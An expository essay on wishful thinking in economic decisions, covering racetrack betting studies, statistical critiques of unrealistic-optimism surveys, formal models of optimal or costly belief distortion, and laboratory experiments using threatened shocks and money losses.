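# Wishful Thinking in Economic Decisions: Evidence, Explanations and Costs

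## What wishful thinking is and why it is hard to prove

Wishful thinking is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one fears it. Psychologists have studied it for decades. Economists took it up because much of what they study depends on expectations. For example, workers save according to what they expect to need in old age, and investors buy according to what they expect to earn. If hope distorts these expectations, it will distort the resulting choices too.

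In a well-known early study at a racetrack in 1968, the psychologists Knox and Inkster asked bettors how good a chance their horse had of winning, either just before or just after they placed their bet. Those who had just bet gave higher estimates, although betting had not changed the horse's chances. Knox and Inkster attributed the gap to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's own actions, which bettors could reduce by thinking better of the horse they had backed.

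The finding has held up. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, interviewed visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition just before or just after they paid to play games of pure chance, and saw the same pattern. Stevick, Martin and Showalter (1991), in *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance*, found it again among 129 bettors at a track in Charleston, West Virginia. They also found that people who had bet more were not detectably more confident, which is awkward if desire is doing the work, since a bigger bet ought to mean a stronger wish to win. (Bettors chose their own stakes, though, so the comparison is a loose one.)

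The cause is much less certain. Brownstein (2003), in *The effects of coherence-based reasoning on betting decisions*, had people study horses in a simulated race and rate each one's chances three times before betting and once after. Ratings of the horse they would eventually choose rose before the bet, even among people who did not expect to bet. Brownstein's explanation is that once people lean towards a horse, they give more weight to facts in its favour and less to facts in favour of its rivals, until the evidence seems consistent. This can happen without anyone wanting the horse to win. The ratings rose again straight after the bet, so Brownstein's result does not refute Knox and Inkster's, but it does offer another explanation for why people become more confident in the horse they choose.

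### Four things that look like wishful thinking

Suppose a woman opens a restaurant and puts its chance of surviving five years at 80 per cent, when the evidence warrants 50. She has an optimistic bias, meaning a belief more favourable than the evidence warrants, whatever its cause. She may be ignorant of how often restaurants close, in which case the figures would correct her estimate. She may overrate her cooking, which would be overconfidence, meaning an inflated view of one's own ability, performance or precision of judgement. Her overconfidence may or may not be related to what she wants. She is thinking wishfully only if her desire for the restaurant to survive has raised her estimate.

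She may instead believe the correct figure of 50 per cent and open anyway because she likes a gamble. Anyone who sees only that she opened the restaurant cannot tell whether she misjudged the odds.

Racetracks are a good example of this last confusion. Bettors as a group put too much money on long shots and too little on favourites. If a horse wins one race in twenty and a $2 ticket on it pays $30, the ticket returns $1.50 on average. Someone who buys it may wrongly think the horse's chance is better than one in fifteen, or may know the true chance and enjoy the prospect of $30. The economists Snowberg and Wolfers tested which explanation, once it accounted for simple bets to win, could also account for compound bets such as the exacta, where the bettor picks the first two horses in order. Their results favoured misjudged probabilities. Most recent work agrees, according to *The Longshot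 Bias Is a Context Effect*, although in many laboratory experiments people who draw on experience make the opposite error and give rare events too little weight. But a misjudged probability need not be a wishful one, since people may just be bad at telling one in twenty from one in fifteen.

### Updating a belief, and enjoying one

A belief is too favourable when it is more favourable than the objective probability justifies. The objective probability is the chance of the event given the available evidence, so it changes as new evidence arrives. Bayesian updating means revising a probability in response to that evidence exactly as the rules of probability require.

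Suppose a man applies for a job at a firm that hires 30 of every 100 applicants like him. The firm calls 80 per cent of the applicants it later hires and 40 per cent of those it later rejects. So out of 100 applicants, 24 get a call and later a job, while 28 get a call and later a rejection. If the firm calls him, his chance of getting the job rises from 30 per cent to 24 in 52, or about 46 per cent. If it doesn't, he is one of the 48 applicants who get no call, of whom 6 are hired, and his chance falls to 12.5 per cent.

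Across all 100 applicants, these revised beliefs still average 30 per cent, as they should. Suppose instead that applicants who get a call revise their beliefs correctly, but those who hear nothing lower theirs only to 25 per cent. The average belief is then 36 per cent, and the group is too hopeful. Psychologists and economists call this asymmetric updating, which means giving good news more weight than equally informative bad news. They disagree about how often people do it.

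It is not obvious why anyone would think wishfully. In economists' standard model, beliefs matter only because they guide decisions, so believing anything other than the truth brings no benefit, as Caplin and Leahy (2016) point out in *Wishful Thinking*. In this model, a job applicant who overrates his chances may turn down another offer, and he gets nothing in return. To explain why he might overrate them anyway, economists add anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress a person feels now from expecting a future outcome. If the firm takes a month to decide, that month is more pleasant for someone who thinks he will probably get the job. The distress of expecting a bad outcome is called anticipatory anxiety, and a person can relieve it by coming to think the outcome unlikely.

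Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, describe a tradeoff. A person can accept bad news, decide well and live with grim prospects for a while, or play down the news, feel better and suffer from the resulting mistakes later. The same tradeoff helps explain information avoidance, which is declining useful information, even when it is free, because of what it might reveal. A decision-maker in the standard model would never decline free information, since they could ignore it if it proved unhelpful.

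A belief can comfort people, raise their self-esteem or make them more persuasive to others. "Motivated belief" is the wider term for any belief shaped by the benefit of holding it as well as by evidence. Motivated beliefs can also be pessimistic, as in defensive pessimism, where people expect the worst to soften a possible disappointment.

### Finding the desire behind the belief

This explanation is plausible, but almost any optimistic person can be made to fit it afterwards. People who want something usually differ in other ways from people who don't. They have often chosen it, know more about it, and have heard about it mostly from others who chose it too. Even when a motive clearly affects what people believe, it can be a different motive from the one the researcher had in mind. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of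 a 2021 study by Islam of people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop during the COVID-19 pandemic. They deceived themselves about the risk of infection to others, which looks more like a wish to feel decent about going out than a wish to calm their own fears.

A convincing test must vary what people want to be true while keeping the evidence fixed. Engelmann and colleagues did this by flashing one of two kinds of pattern on a screen and asking people which kind they had seen. In some trials one kind carried the risk of an electric shock, and in other trials the other kind did. The picture is the same in both cases, so if people recognise it less often when it is linked to a shock, something about the threat must be responsible. The participants' answers had no effect on whether the shock came. The experimenters also paid for correct answers, which economists call an accuracy incentive,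 so a comforting answer could cost money. Finally, they varied the ambiguity of the patterns, meaning how far they could be read in more than one way, because a perfectly clear picture leaves little room for wishful thinking.

The racetrack study comes fairly close to this standard, because placing a bet gives a person a stake in one horse without changing anything about the horses. But a bet is also a decision the bettor has to live with. Knox and Inkster attribute their result to that decision rather than to the money, though their design cannot separate the two.

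Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely assign desires at random, so they look for other signs of wishful thinking. Bénabou and Tirole propose three that distinguish motivated beliefs from mechanical errors of reasoning. First, motivated errors lean in the direction that suits the person. Second, being clever does not prevent them. In work by Kahan and colleagues, people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy reasoned better than others about neutral questions, but in a more self-serving way about climate change and gun control. Third, people get angry when their motivated beliefs are challenged, whereas someone who was merely confused would welcome the correction. These signs are useful, but I would not rely on them alone, since clever people also know more arguments for their own side and anyone can be annoyed by a stranger's correction.

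### "It won't happen to me"

For a long time the most popular evidence of optimism came from asking people to compare themselves with others. In the psychologist Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), 258 college students estimated how their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. Overall they rated themselves more likely than average to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Later studies typically used a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). The reasoning is that everyone's risks, averaged together, must equal the average risk, so the answers should average zero, and a negative average for heart disease means the group is too optimistic.

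Most people can have a below-average risk, so a group can look optimistic even if nobody in it has made a mistake. Suppose 80 people in 100 have a 2 per cent risk of some illness and the other 20 have a 22 per cent risk. The average risk is 6 per cent, so the 80 are right to say that theirs is lower. If they circle −1, the other 20 would have to circle +4 to balance them, but the scale stops at +3. Even if all 20 circle +3, the group's average score is −0.2.

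*Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Harris and Hahn, 2011) showed that unbiased answers can produce the usual results for purely statistical reasons. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with people who know their own future exactly. About 6 per cent of people in Britain get lung cancer. They circle +3, and the other 94 per cent, who know they are safe, circle a cautious −1. The average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which looks like strong optimism even though nobody is biased.

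Sampling makes the problem worse. A sample of 100 contains 6 future patients on average, but it is somewhat more likely to contain fewer than 6 (44 per cent) than more (39 per cent). With 5, the score falls to −0.80. This imbalance is larger in smaller samples.

Third, honest error can lead people to rate themselves safer than average. People tend to overestimate how common rare events are, because no guess can be below zero. Suppose 1 per cent of people will get an illness but everyone believes the figure is 5 per cent. What people know about themselves, such as their family history or whether they smoke, still reflects the true rate of 1 per cent. Most of them will therefore have good reason to put their own risk below 5 per cent, and on average they will rate themselves safer than the "average person", whose risk they have overestimated.

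One might hope to escape by asking about the median, the person in the middle, since half the population at most can be better than that. In an often-quoted study by Svenson, 77 per cent of Swedish subjects thought themselves safer drivers than the median. But Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, showed that this is not a contradiction either, provided that people are unsure of their own skill. Their example has three equally common kinds of driver, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 0, 40 and 80 per cent. Nobody knows at first which kind they are. Then everyone drives for one period:

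| Drivers (300 in all) | Chance of accident | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high-skilled | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 100 medium-skilled | 40% | 60 | 40 |
| 100 low-skilled | 80% | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 40% on average | 180 | 120 |

Of 300 drivers, 180 have had no accident, and 100 of those 180 are high-skilled. By Bayes' rule, a driver with no accident has a 5 in 9 chance of belonging to the top third, and her expected accident rate is 22 per cent, against 40 per cent for the population. All 180 should therefore rate themselves above the median, although they make up 60 per cent of drivers. The 120 who crashed think worse of themselves, and the average of everybody's full beliefs matches the true population exactly, as it did for the job applicants. *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) concludes that better-than-average data alone cannot show overconfidence.

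People may still be biased, but it takes a better test to show it. Benoit, Dubra and Moore's *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?* later introduced tests that meet the Bayesian objection. In two experiments with easy quizzes, people still placed themselves too high, by more than would be possible if they were all rational and cared only about money.

Weinstein's kind of survey can be checked in another way. If the scores are a statistical by-product, they should track how common an event is, so people should look pessimistic about good things that rarely happen, whereas real optimists should expect those too. Weinstein's good events included fairly common ones, such as owning a home and living past eighty. When Harris and colleagues asked about a wider range, people rated their chances well above average for owning a home (+1.28) and below average for living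 past 90 (−0.45, from the table in a 2017 *Correction* to the paper). In five studies that controlled for the statistical effects, they found no remaining optimism. Kruger and Burrus, in *Egocentrism and focalism*, had found much the same split between rare and common events, which they attributed to people considering their own chances and forgetting that everyone else's are similar. That would be a real error, but not one caused by desire.

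Optimism researchers have replied, in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, that these criticisms mainly affect one of four ways of measuring optimism, the comparison of a whole group with its own average. That seems fair, since comparing a person's expectation with that person's actual risk avoids the problem. But group comparisons are still used. *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?* reports surveys from the pandemic's first wave in Europe that classed between 49 per cent of respondents (in Switzerland) and 63 per cent (in Italy) as optimists based on comparative ratings. Infection was uncommon then and people's exposure varied widely, which are the conditions under which correct answers look optimistic.

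### Three questions for every case

Any claim of wishful thinking in an economic decision requires evidence that the belief was wrong, that desire caused it, and that it changed a decision.

The racetrack study does only moderately well. On the first, the two groups of bettors had much the same evidence and gave different answers, so at least one group was off. But nobody compared the estimates with how often such horses win, so the people who had already bet may have been nearer the truth. On the second, the bet changed both the stake and the commitment, so either could explain the added confidence. On the third, the bettors whose confidence had risen had already bet, so the extra confidence could not have affected that bet, though it may have affected their enjoyment of the race.

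## How economic models explain beliefs bent by desire

Suppose a woman with £1,000 can stake any part of it on a bet that she has a 60 per cent chance of winning. She gains the amount she staked if she wins and loses it if she doesn't. Economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in their wealth, so that halving it hurts as much as doubling it pleases. On that assumption, the best share of her wealth to stake is twice the chance of winning minus one, which is 20 per cent, or £200. Being able to place that bet is worth as much to her as a gift of about £20.

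If she believes her chance is 70 per cent, she will stake £400. The true odds haven't changed, so she is taking far too much risk and would be about £2 better off not betting. In the standard model, her false belief brings no benefit to make up for this.

### Enjoying the wait

One benefit of wishful beliefs is anticipatory utility, the pleasure people get now from expecting something good. The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons took the idea of anticipation furthest. In Caplin and Leahy's summary, he held that people care about the future only because thinking about it makes them happy or unhappy now. In 1987 George Loewenstein used anticipation to explain why people sometimes hurry to get something unpleasant over with, to shorten the dread, and postpone a treat to savour the prospect. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) built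 such feelings into the standard theory of choice under risk and showed that they can lead people to depart from their own earlier plans.

If expecting a good outcome feels good, a person can gain by expecting it too confidently. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, worked out how far she should go. They assume that a person's well-being is the average of how she feels in each period of her life, and that how she feels depends partly on what she expects. She holds whatever beliefs make that average as high as possible. With one period of waiting and one in which the outcome arrives, this comes to:

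well-being = ½ × (the utility she expects, given her beliefs) + ½ × (the utility she will get on average, given the true probabilities)

Utility is the economist's measure of how well off an outcome leaves someone. She must act on her beliefs, so she cannot enjoy the thought of being rich next year while saving as though she will be poor, and in the betting example she cannot believe in a 70 per cent chance and stake only £200. The table shows how much the bet is worth to her under different beliefs, measured as the gift of money that would please her equally.

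| Chance of winning she believes in | Her stake | What the bet feels worth while she waits | What it is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the truth) | £200 | £20.3 | £20.3 |
| 61% | £220 | £24.7 | £20.1 |
| 62% | £240 | £29.5 | £19.5 |
| 65% | £300 | £46.8 | £14.9 |
| 70% | £400 | £85.8 | −£2.4 |
| 82% | £640 | £248 | −£106 |

A belief of 61 per cent makes the bet feel more than £4 better and costs her about 20p. A belief of 62 per cent roughly doubles the pleasure but quadruples the cost. Brunnermeier and Parker call these a first-order gain and a second-order cost, because for small errors the gain grows in proportion to the error and the cost in proportion to its square. The cost is tiny at first because £200 is the best stake and stakes close to it are nearly as good, just as a step sideways from the top of a hill loses hardly any height. So in a bet like this one, a slightly optimistic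 belief always leaves her better off than the exact truth.

The bias that maximises her well-being is more than slight, though. If the wait counts as much as the outcome, she is best off when she believes the probability is about 82 per cent. She then stakes nearly two thirds of her money, which, judged by outcomes alone, is as bad for her as a certain loss of more than £100. If the wait counted for less, her best belief would be closer to the truth.

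Brunnermeier and Parker's model limits what people can believe. Nobody can believe in something impossible, so a person can be sure that her lottery ticket will win but not that she will win without a ticket. She starts life with optimistic beliefs and revises them by Bayes' rule, so her beliefs are consistent, though wrong from the start. People in the model overrate their investments and save too little for the future. They can also be cautious with ordinary investments and still buy lottery tickets, because a small stake buys a small chance of a huge prize to dream about.

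Akerlof and Dickens applied the same tradeoff in 1982 to workers who play down the dangers of their jobs, and a later version of optimal expectations applies it to people who decline a test for Huntington's disease.

The calculation is odd, however, because some part of the woman must know that the true figure is 60 per cent in order to settle on 82, yet she sincerely believes in 82. Brunnermeier and Parker deal with this by having beliefs settled once, before she makes any decisions. Caplin and Leahy note that one could picture parents choosing beliefs for their children, so that two people really are involved. They also point out that settling beliefs only once makes it hard to describe someone who repeatedly forms new wishful beliefs.

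### Paying to believe

In the 2019 version of *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy drop the assumption that a wishful thinker weighs the mistakes she may make later. Instead, the evidence limits her, because the further a belief strays from it, the harder the belief is to maintain. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical quantity that roughly captures how easily experience would lead someone to reject the chosen belief in favour of the objective one. They divide it by a number θ (theta), which represents how easily she can manipulate her beliefs. If θ is zero she cannot fool herself, and if it is infinite she can believe anything possible.

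With two outcomes, the solution takes only a few lines. Let D be the difference in utility between the good outcome and the bad one. Every extra percentage point of belief in the good outcome adds the same amount of pleasure, in proportion to D. The cost of each extra point keeps rising, because it is proportional to the gap between the logarithm of the odds she believes in and the logarithm of the objective odds. She stops when the next point would cost as much as it is worth, which gives:

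believed odds = objective odds × e^(θD)

where e is about 2.72. So she multiplies the odds of the good outcome by a number that depends on how much she wants it. With more than two outcomes the same rule applies to each pair.

If the objective odds are 1 to 1 and θD equals 1, she believes the odds are 2.72 to 1, which is a chance of about 73 per cent. With the same θD, she believes a 10 per cent chance is 23 per cent, a 90 per cent chance is 96 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance is 99.6 per cent. A chance of zero stays at zero. The gap is largest at a chance of about 38 per cent, which she believes is 62 per cent. Caplin and Leahy suggest that this helps to explain gambling, since people can believe they are likely to win a bet that they will probably lose.

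Wishful thinking requires more than an uncertain outcome. Nobody knows how a coin will land, but if everyone knows the coin is fair, there is little room to believe that the chance of heads is anything but one half. Caplin and Leahy would describe this as a case where θ is very small. In their formula, wishful thinking can therefore depend separately on how close the odds are to even and on how ambiguous the evidence about those odds is.

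They also apply the formula to putting things off. A person can do a task now at a cost of 1, or wait. If she waits, she is equally likely to be free later, when the task will cost her ½, or busy, when it will cost her 2. Waiting costs 1.25 on average, so she should do the task now. But being free is better than being busy by 1.5, so with θ set to 1 she multiplies the odds of being free by e^1.5, or about 4.5. She now believes she has an 82 per cent chance of being free, expects waiting to cost 0.77, and puts the task off.

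Someone watching her could not tell that her beliefs were wrong. Caplin and Leahy show that a wishful thinker of this kind makes the same choices as a person with accurate beliefs who happens to like risk more. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for a person whom somebody else is trying to influence. This is the problem of the restaurant owner again, now built into the mathematics. To tell wrong beliefs from a taste for risk, researchers have to ask people what they believe as well as watch what they do. (The exact formula depends on how one measures distance from the evidence. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) works with a broader family of measures.)

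Caplin and Leahy offer a second model, in which people bear a cost for distorting each new piece of evidence. The wishful thinker combines evidence with her earlier beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, but she misjudges what the evidence means. She overestimates how likely it was to appear if the good outcome is coming and underestimates how likely it was otherwise. This can produce asymmetric updating, and it can also move two people's beliefs further apart. If one hopes that a new drug works and the other hopes that it doesn't, a weak and inconclusive trial can leave each of them more confident than before. The first model cannot produce this result, because in it any news that raises the objective odds tends to raise everyone's believed odds too. A drawback of the second model is that small distortions can accumulate over the years until a person's beliefs are far from what the evidence supports.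 Caplin and Leahy suggest that people may distort news day to day and occasionally reassess their beliefs.

### Desire as a kind of evidence

*Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) arrives at the same formula without having people weigh costs and benefits. People in this model want accurate beliefs and trust the ones they have, but their desires influence what they believe. The model multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(ψf), where f is the utility the person gets from that outcome and ψ (psi) measures how optimistic the person is, then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If ψ is zero, the person is a realist. If it is negative, the person is a pessimist and thinks feared outcomes are more likely than they are, which Caplin and Leahy's formula does not allow for.

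Mayraz's model starts from "indifference beliefs", the beliefs a person would hold if all the outcomes were equally good. If there are at least three possible outcomes, the formula for how desires change these beliefs follows from four assumptions. Desire cannot lead a person to see an impossible outcome as possible, or a possible one as impossible. Making every outcome better by the same amount leaves beliefs unchanged. Changing how much someone wants one outcome does not alter the relative odds they give the others. Small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in beliefs.

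Mayraz points out that the result looks just like Bayesian updating, with desire in the place of evidence. In the earlier example, a call from the firm doubles a job applicant's odds, raising his chance from 30 per cent to 46. If he wants the job enough for e^(ψf) to equal 2, the desire has the same effect on his belief as the call, so he puts his chance at 46 per cent before the firm has called. If the firm then calls, he raises his estimate to 63 per cent.

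This suggests a simple explanation for the racetrack study. Before betting, people don't care which horse wins. Afterwards they do, so their estimate of their horse's chances rises although they have learned nothing. It also suggests that commitments can escalate. Suppose the woman with £1,000 correctly believes her chance of winning is 60 per cent and stakes £200. If ψ is 1, her belief then rises to 69 per cent, and if she may change her stake she will raise it to about £385. Given the true 60 per cent chance, the bet is then worth only about £1 to her, and a slightly more optimistic person would be better off not betting at all.

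Mayraz also applies the model to crime. A longer prison sentence makes getting caught worse, which gives an optimistic criminal a stronger motive to believe it won't happen, and this belief weakens the deterrent. Raising the chance of arrest doesn't have this side effect.

Kovach (2020), in *Twisting the truth*, starts from what a wishful thinker's choices would look like and sets out two axioms, or basic requirements, for them. The first is that, given what she already has, she chooses like the ordinary decision-maker of economics, with definite probabilities and consistent tastes. The second limits how her choices can change when she acquires something. Suppose she would rather bet on rain than on sunshine, and then inherits an umbrella shop, which does well when it rains. The axiom requires her still to prefer the bet on rain. If she had preferred the bet on sunshine, the axiom would allow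 her to switch to the bet on rain once she owned the shop.

Kovach proves that anyone who satisfies both axioms behaves as if she had multiplied the probability of each outcome by a number that rises with how well her possessions do in that outcome. Mayraz's exponential is one such multiplier. This result is useful because wishful thinking and ordinary prudence lead to opposite bets. The owner of an umbrella shop already earns money if it rains, so a prudent owner would bet on sunshine. If she bets on rain instead, caution cannot explain her choice, and researchers can observe this without asking what she believes.

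### Which predictions separate the models

All these models can predict optimistic investors, so finding such investors gives little reason to favor one model over another. The models differ more in their predictions about what makes the bias larger or smaller.

| | Brunnermeier and Parker | Caplin and Leahy | Mayraz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes become more costly | Bias shrinks | No reason to shrink | No effect |
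| The good outcome becomes more attractive | Bias grows, if mistakes cost no more than before | Bias grows | Bias grows |
| The evidence becomes more ambiguous | No direct effect in the basic model | Bias grows | Bias grows |
| The person has no stake yet | Risky options look too good | Risky options look too good | No bias |

The sharpest test is how beliefs change with the consequences of a mistake. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people are careful when a lot depends on being right, and they should be certain of the best possible outcome when nothing does. That is too strong, since most football fans whose opinion affects nothing are not certain their team will win. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that there may be other limits on how far beliefs can move and say these could be added to the model, though this would bring it closer to Caplin and Leahy's.

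In Mayraz's model, the seriousness of a possible mistake affects people's bias only if it prompts them to look for more information, which reduces their uncertainty and therefore the bias. If Mayraz is right and good information is hard to find, people making big decisions, such as buying a house or choosing a career, may be as biased as people choosing a lottery number.

Experiments that pay people for accuracy can test these models. Mayraz ran one, also in 2011 and reported in a paper also called *Wishful Thinking*. Participants looked at the past prices of a financial asset and earned a bonus for accurately predicting a later price. Some also received a payment that rose with the price, and others a payment that fell with it. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher prices, although they could have insured themselves by predicting lower ones. The bias was smaller when the charts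 left less room for doubt, and it did not depend on the size of the accuracy bonus. Both results fit Mayraz's model better than Brunnermeier and Parker's.

In *Testing Models of Belief Bias*, Coutts (2015) used an experiment to distinguish Brunnermeier and Parker's theory from one in which distorting beliefs has a psychological cost. The experiment varied the prizes attached to an event and the payment for accurate beliefs about it. In the published version, higher payments for accuracy raised the probabilities people reported, in many cases taking them further from the truth. Brunnermeier and Parker's model predicts the opposite. The result fits the psychological-cost theory better, because the accuracy payment gives people one more thing to look forward to, and so a reason to think they are right. Overall, however, Coutts concluded that theories of this kind do not explain how beliefs respond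 to money.

Findings on whether ambiguity increases wishful thinking are mixed. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, notes that Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking when the evidence was more ambiguous, whereas Hu and Papadokonstantaki found that asymmetric updating disappeared under ambiguity. The two experiments are not really comparable, because Hu and Papadokonstantaki studied beliefs that affect how people see themselves.

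Qiao also reports that Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains, which the exponential formula does not easily explain. The formula uses only the difference between the good outcome and the bad one, so avoiding a £20 loss should bias beliefs as much as winning £20, unless losing £20 matters more to people than winning it. Many psychologists think losses do matter more, but that would predict a smaller bias for gains rather than none.

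### Can anyone choose what to believe?

A theory in which people choose their beliefs seems to describe something that nobody can do. A man offered £1,000 to believe that it will snow in London on 1 August could say that he believed it, but he couldn't make himself believe it.

Economists who model people as choosing their beliefs mostly don't mean that the choice is deliberate. Brunnermeier and Parker describe the process as hard-wired and subconscious, and the people in their model do not know that their beliefs may be biased. They suggest that someone might start with an optimistic first impression ("this paper will be easy to write") and think harder about it only when being wrong would have serious consequences. Caplin and Leahy leave open whether people distort their beliefs consciously.

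People don't have to distort a belief in one step. Bénabou (2015), in *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs*, distinguishes why people want a distorted belief from how they come to have it. They may want it for comfort, or because confidence can spur them to work harder. They can come to have it by avoiding information, or by taking in bad news but paying it less attention, interpreting it as harmless, or forgetting it sooner than good news. They can also manufacture reassuring evidence. In Bénabou's example, a sick man pushes himself through difficult or even dangerous activities partly to prove that nothing is wrong, then treats his success as impartial evidence. People can take each of these steps even though they can't simply decide to feel well.

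Qiao's own experiment looked at one such step, choosing between explanations. A computer picked one of two urns, X or Y, and drew a coloured ball from it. Participants saw the ball and stated how likely it was that the urn was X. They did not know which of two carts the urns were on, and the mix of colours differed between the carts, so the same ball could point to X on one cart and to Y on the other. In some rounds participants earned more if the urn was X, which raised their stated belief in X by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Most participants seemed to take account of both carts, and their beliefs moved by only 0.5 points. But about 17 per cent seemed to pick whichever cart best fitted the ball and ignore the other, and their beliefs moved by 8.4 points. People who rely on a single explanation can switch to a more pleasant one, while those who consider both can only adjust how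 likely they think each is. The size of the groups is less certain. Under different assumptions about how much people's answers vary at random, about a third of participants fell into the single-explanation group.

So the objection refutes the idea that people believe things at will, but not the models. The reply does create a difficulty, mainly for Brunnermeier and Parker. If the process is automatic and works through attention and memory, there is no particular reason to expect it to find the belief that makes a person happiest on average. It might stop well short, or carry on after the mistakes have become ruinous. Caplin and Leahy have a related difficulty. In their main model the person foresees how her choices will bend her own beliefs, and it is hard to see how someone could know that and still be taken in. They also consider a naive version, in which she doesn't foresee this and so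 values a thing more once she owns it, a well-known experimental finding. Mayraz's model needs neither foresight nor a hidden calculation, but it doesn't explain why desire should affect belief.

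## Threatened shocks and losses: laboratory tests of anxiety

Engelmann and colleagues ran five experiments on 1,714 people between 2018 and 2023 to test whether anticipatory anxiety makes people think wishfully. Whenever they threatened people with something unpleasant, they found wishful thinking. But the amount of wishful thinking depended little on how bad the threat was or how much money people could lose by being wrong, although most economic models predict that at least one of these should matter.

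### One trial, step by step

For the first experiment, 60 people came one at a time to a laboratory in Amsterdam. The experimenters wired one of each person's wrists to a device that gives mild electric shocks. She tried out a series of them, rating each from 0 (not painful at all) to 10 (extremely painful), until she had given a rating between 7 and 9 three times in a row. She then did 216 trials, which went like this:

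1. The screen reminds her which patterns are dangerous in this round (those leaning right, say) and whether she can win €1 or €20 for accuracy.
2. A striped patch leaning left or right appears for 0.15 seconds.
3. She presses a key to say which way it leaned, then says how sure she is, from 50 per cent (a pure guess) to 100 per cent.
4. She waits for between two and eight seconds.
5. If the patch leaned right, she has a one-in-three chance of a shock. If it leaned left, she gets none.

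Her answer can win her money but can't protect her, so she does best to report what she saw. But the wait is more comfortable if she thinks the patch leaned left.

Suppose she would get 70 patches in 100 right if there were no shocks. With the threat of a shock, she switches to the harmless answer on 5 patches in every 100. These switches correct mistakes when the patch is harmless, raising her accuracy to 75 per cent, and create mistakes when it is dangerous, lowering her accuracy to 65 per cent. Engelmann and colleagues measure wishful thinking by subtracting the second figure from the first, which gives 10 points here. Someone who always chose the harmless answer would score 100, and someone who always chose the dangerous one would score −100.

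Each direction was the dangerous one in half of the rounds, so the gap can't come from people being better at seeing one direction or preferring one key.

### Paying for an honest answer

People may misreport how confident they are, so the shock experiment used an incentive-compatible payment rule, under which people do best by telling the truth. After a participant stated her confidence in an answer, the computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. If the number was no higher than her stated confidence, she won the prize for a correct answer. If it was higher, she instead played a lottery for the same prize, with the number as her percentage chance of winning.

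Say she is really 70 per cent sure. If she claims 90 and the computer draws 80, she has to rely on her own answer, which has a 70 per cent chance of winning, when she could have had a lottery with an 80 per cent chance. If she claims 55 and the computer draws 60, she gets a lottery with a 60 per cent chance when her own answer was the better bet. If she tells the truth, she always gets the better of the two. This holds whether she likes or dislikes risk, because there is only one prize and her claim affects only her chance of winning it.

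The payment rule penalizes small exaggerations only slightly. A participant who overstates her confidence by 10 points lowers her chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 20 cents when the prize is €20 and 1 cent when it is €1. The experimenters also paid for only one randomly chosen trial at each prize level. Participants therefore had a reason to be honest, but not a strong reason to resist a slightly comforting belief.

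The confidence ratings gave much the same result as the key presses. People's belief in the correct answer was about 3 points lower when that answer was the dangerous one. In the later experiments, which were online, Engelmann and colleagues dropped the ratings to keep the instructions short and paid participants for correct answers on randomly chosen trials.

### A formula for self-deception

Engelmann and colleagues' model has a person form an honest impression of the patch and then shift it towards the harmless answer. The shift relieves some of her dread. It also makes her less likely to win the prize, and it takes mental effort. The model uses five quantities:

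- **q** is the chance of a shock if the patch was dangerous (one third).
- **Z** is how bad the shock is.
- **σ** (sigma) is how much she suffers in advance from expecting it.
- **M** is the prize for accuracy.
- **λ** (lambda) is how hard it is to fool herself. The model assumes that this is harder when the patch is clearer.

If she shifts her belief by an amount d, her dread falls by σqZ × d. Her expected winnings fall by ½M × d² (the model lets the computer draw any number from 0 to 100, which halves the penalty described above). The mental effort costs her λ × d². As in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, a small enough shift always pays. The best shift is σqZ/(M + 2λ). She makes it upwards when the correct answer is the harmless one and downwards when it is the dangerous one, so the gap is twice as large:

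W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Suppose that the shock is as bad for her as losing €3, that σ is 0.5 and that λ is 4.5. Then 2σqZ equals 1. With a €1 prize, the gap is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 points. With a €20 prize, it is 1/(20 + 9), or about 3.4 points. These values are only an illustration, but for any values the formula predicts that the gap is positive, is larger when the patches are harder to read, shrinks as the prize grows, and grows in proportion to how bad the threat is.

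### The first four experiments

The online experiments replaced the shocks with losses of money. Participants received a sum at the start and, as with the shocks, had a one-in-three chance of losing part of it on each trial in which the dangerous pattern appeared. In one experiment, each loss came with an animation of an exploding bag of money.

| Threat | People | What they had to judge | Pay for accuracy | Gap in accuracy |
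|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 60 | Which way one patch leaned | €1 or €20 | 4 points |
| Losing £0.10 or £5 | 221 | Which way one patch leaned | £0.10 or £8 | 17 points |
| Losing £1 | 426 | Which way eight patches mostly leaned | £0.05 or £10 | 4 points |
| Losing £1 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | £0.05 or £10 | 8 points |

The first prediction held in all four experiments. Overall, people correctly identified 78.1 per cent of harmless patterns and 69.8 per cent of dangerous ones. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the threat removed almost a third of people's advantage over guessing.

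Engelmann and colleagues can't fully explain why the gap varied so much. They suggest that the gap was small in the shock experiment partly because the recruitment message mentioned shocks, which may have kept the most anxious people away.

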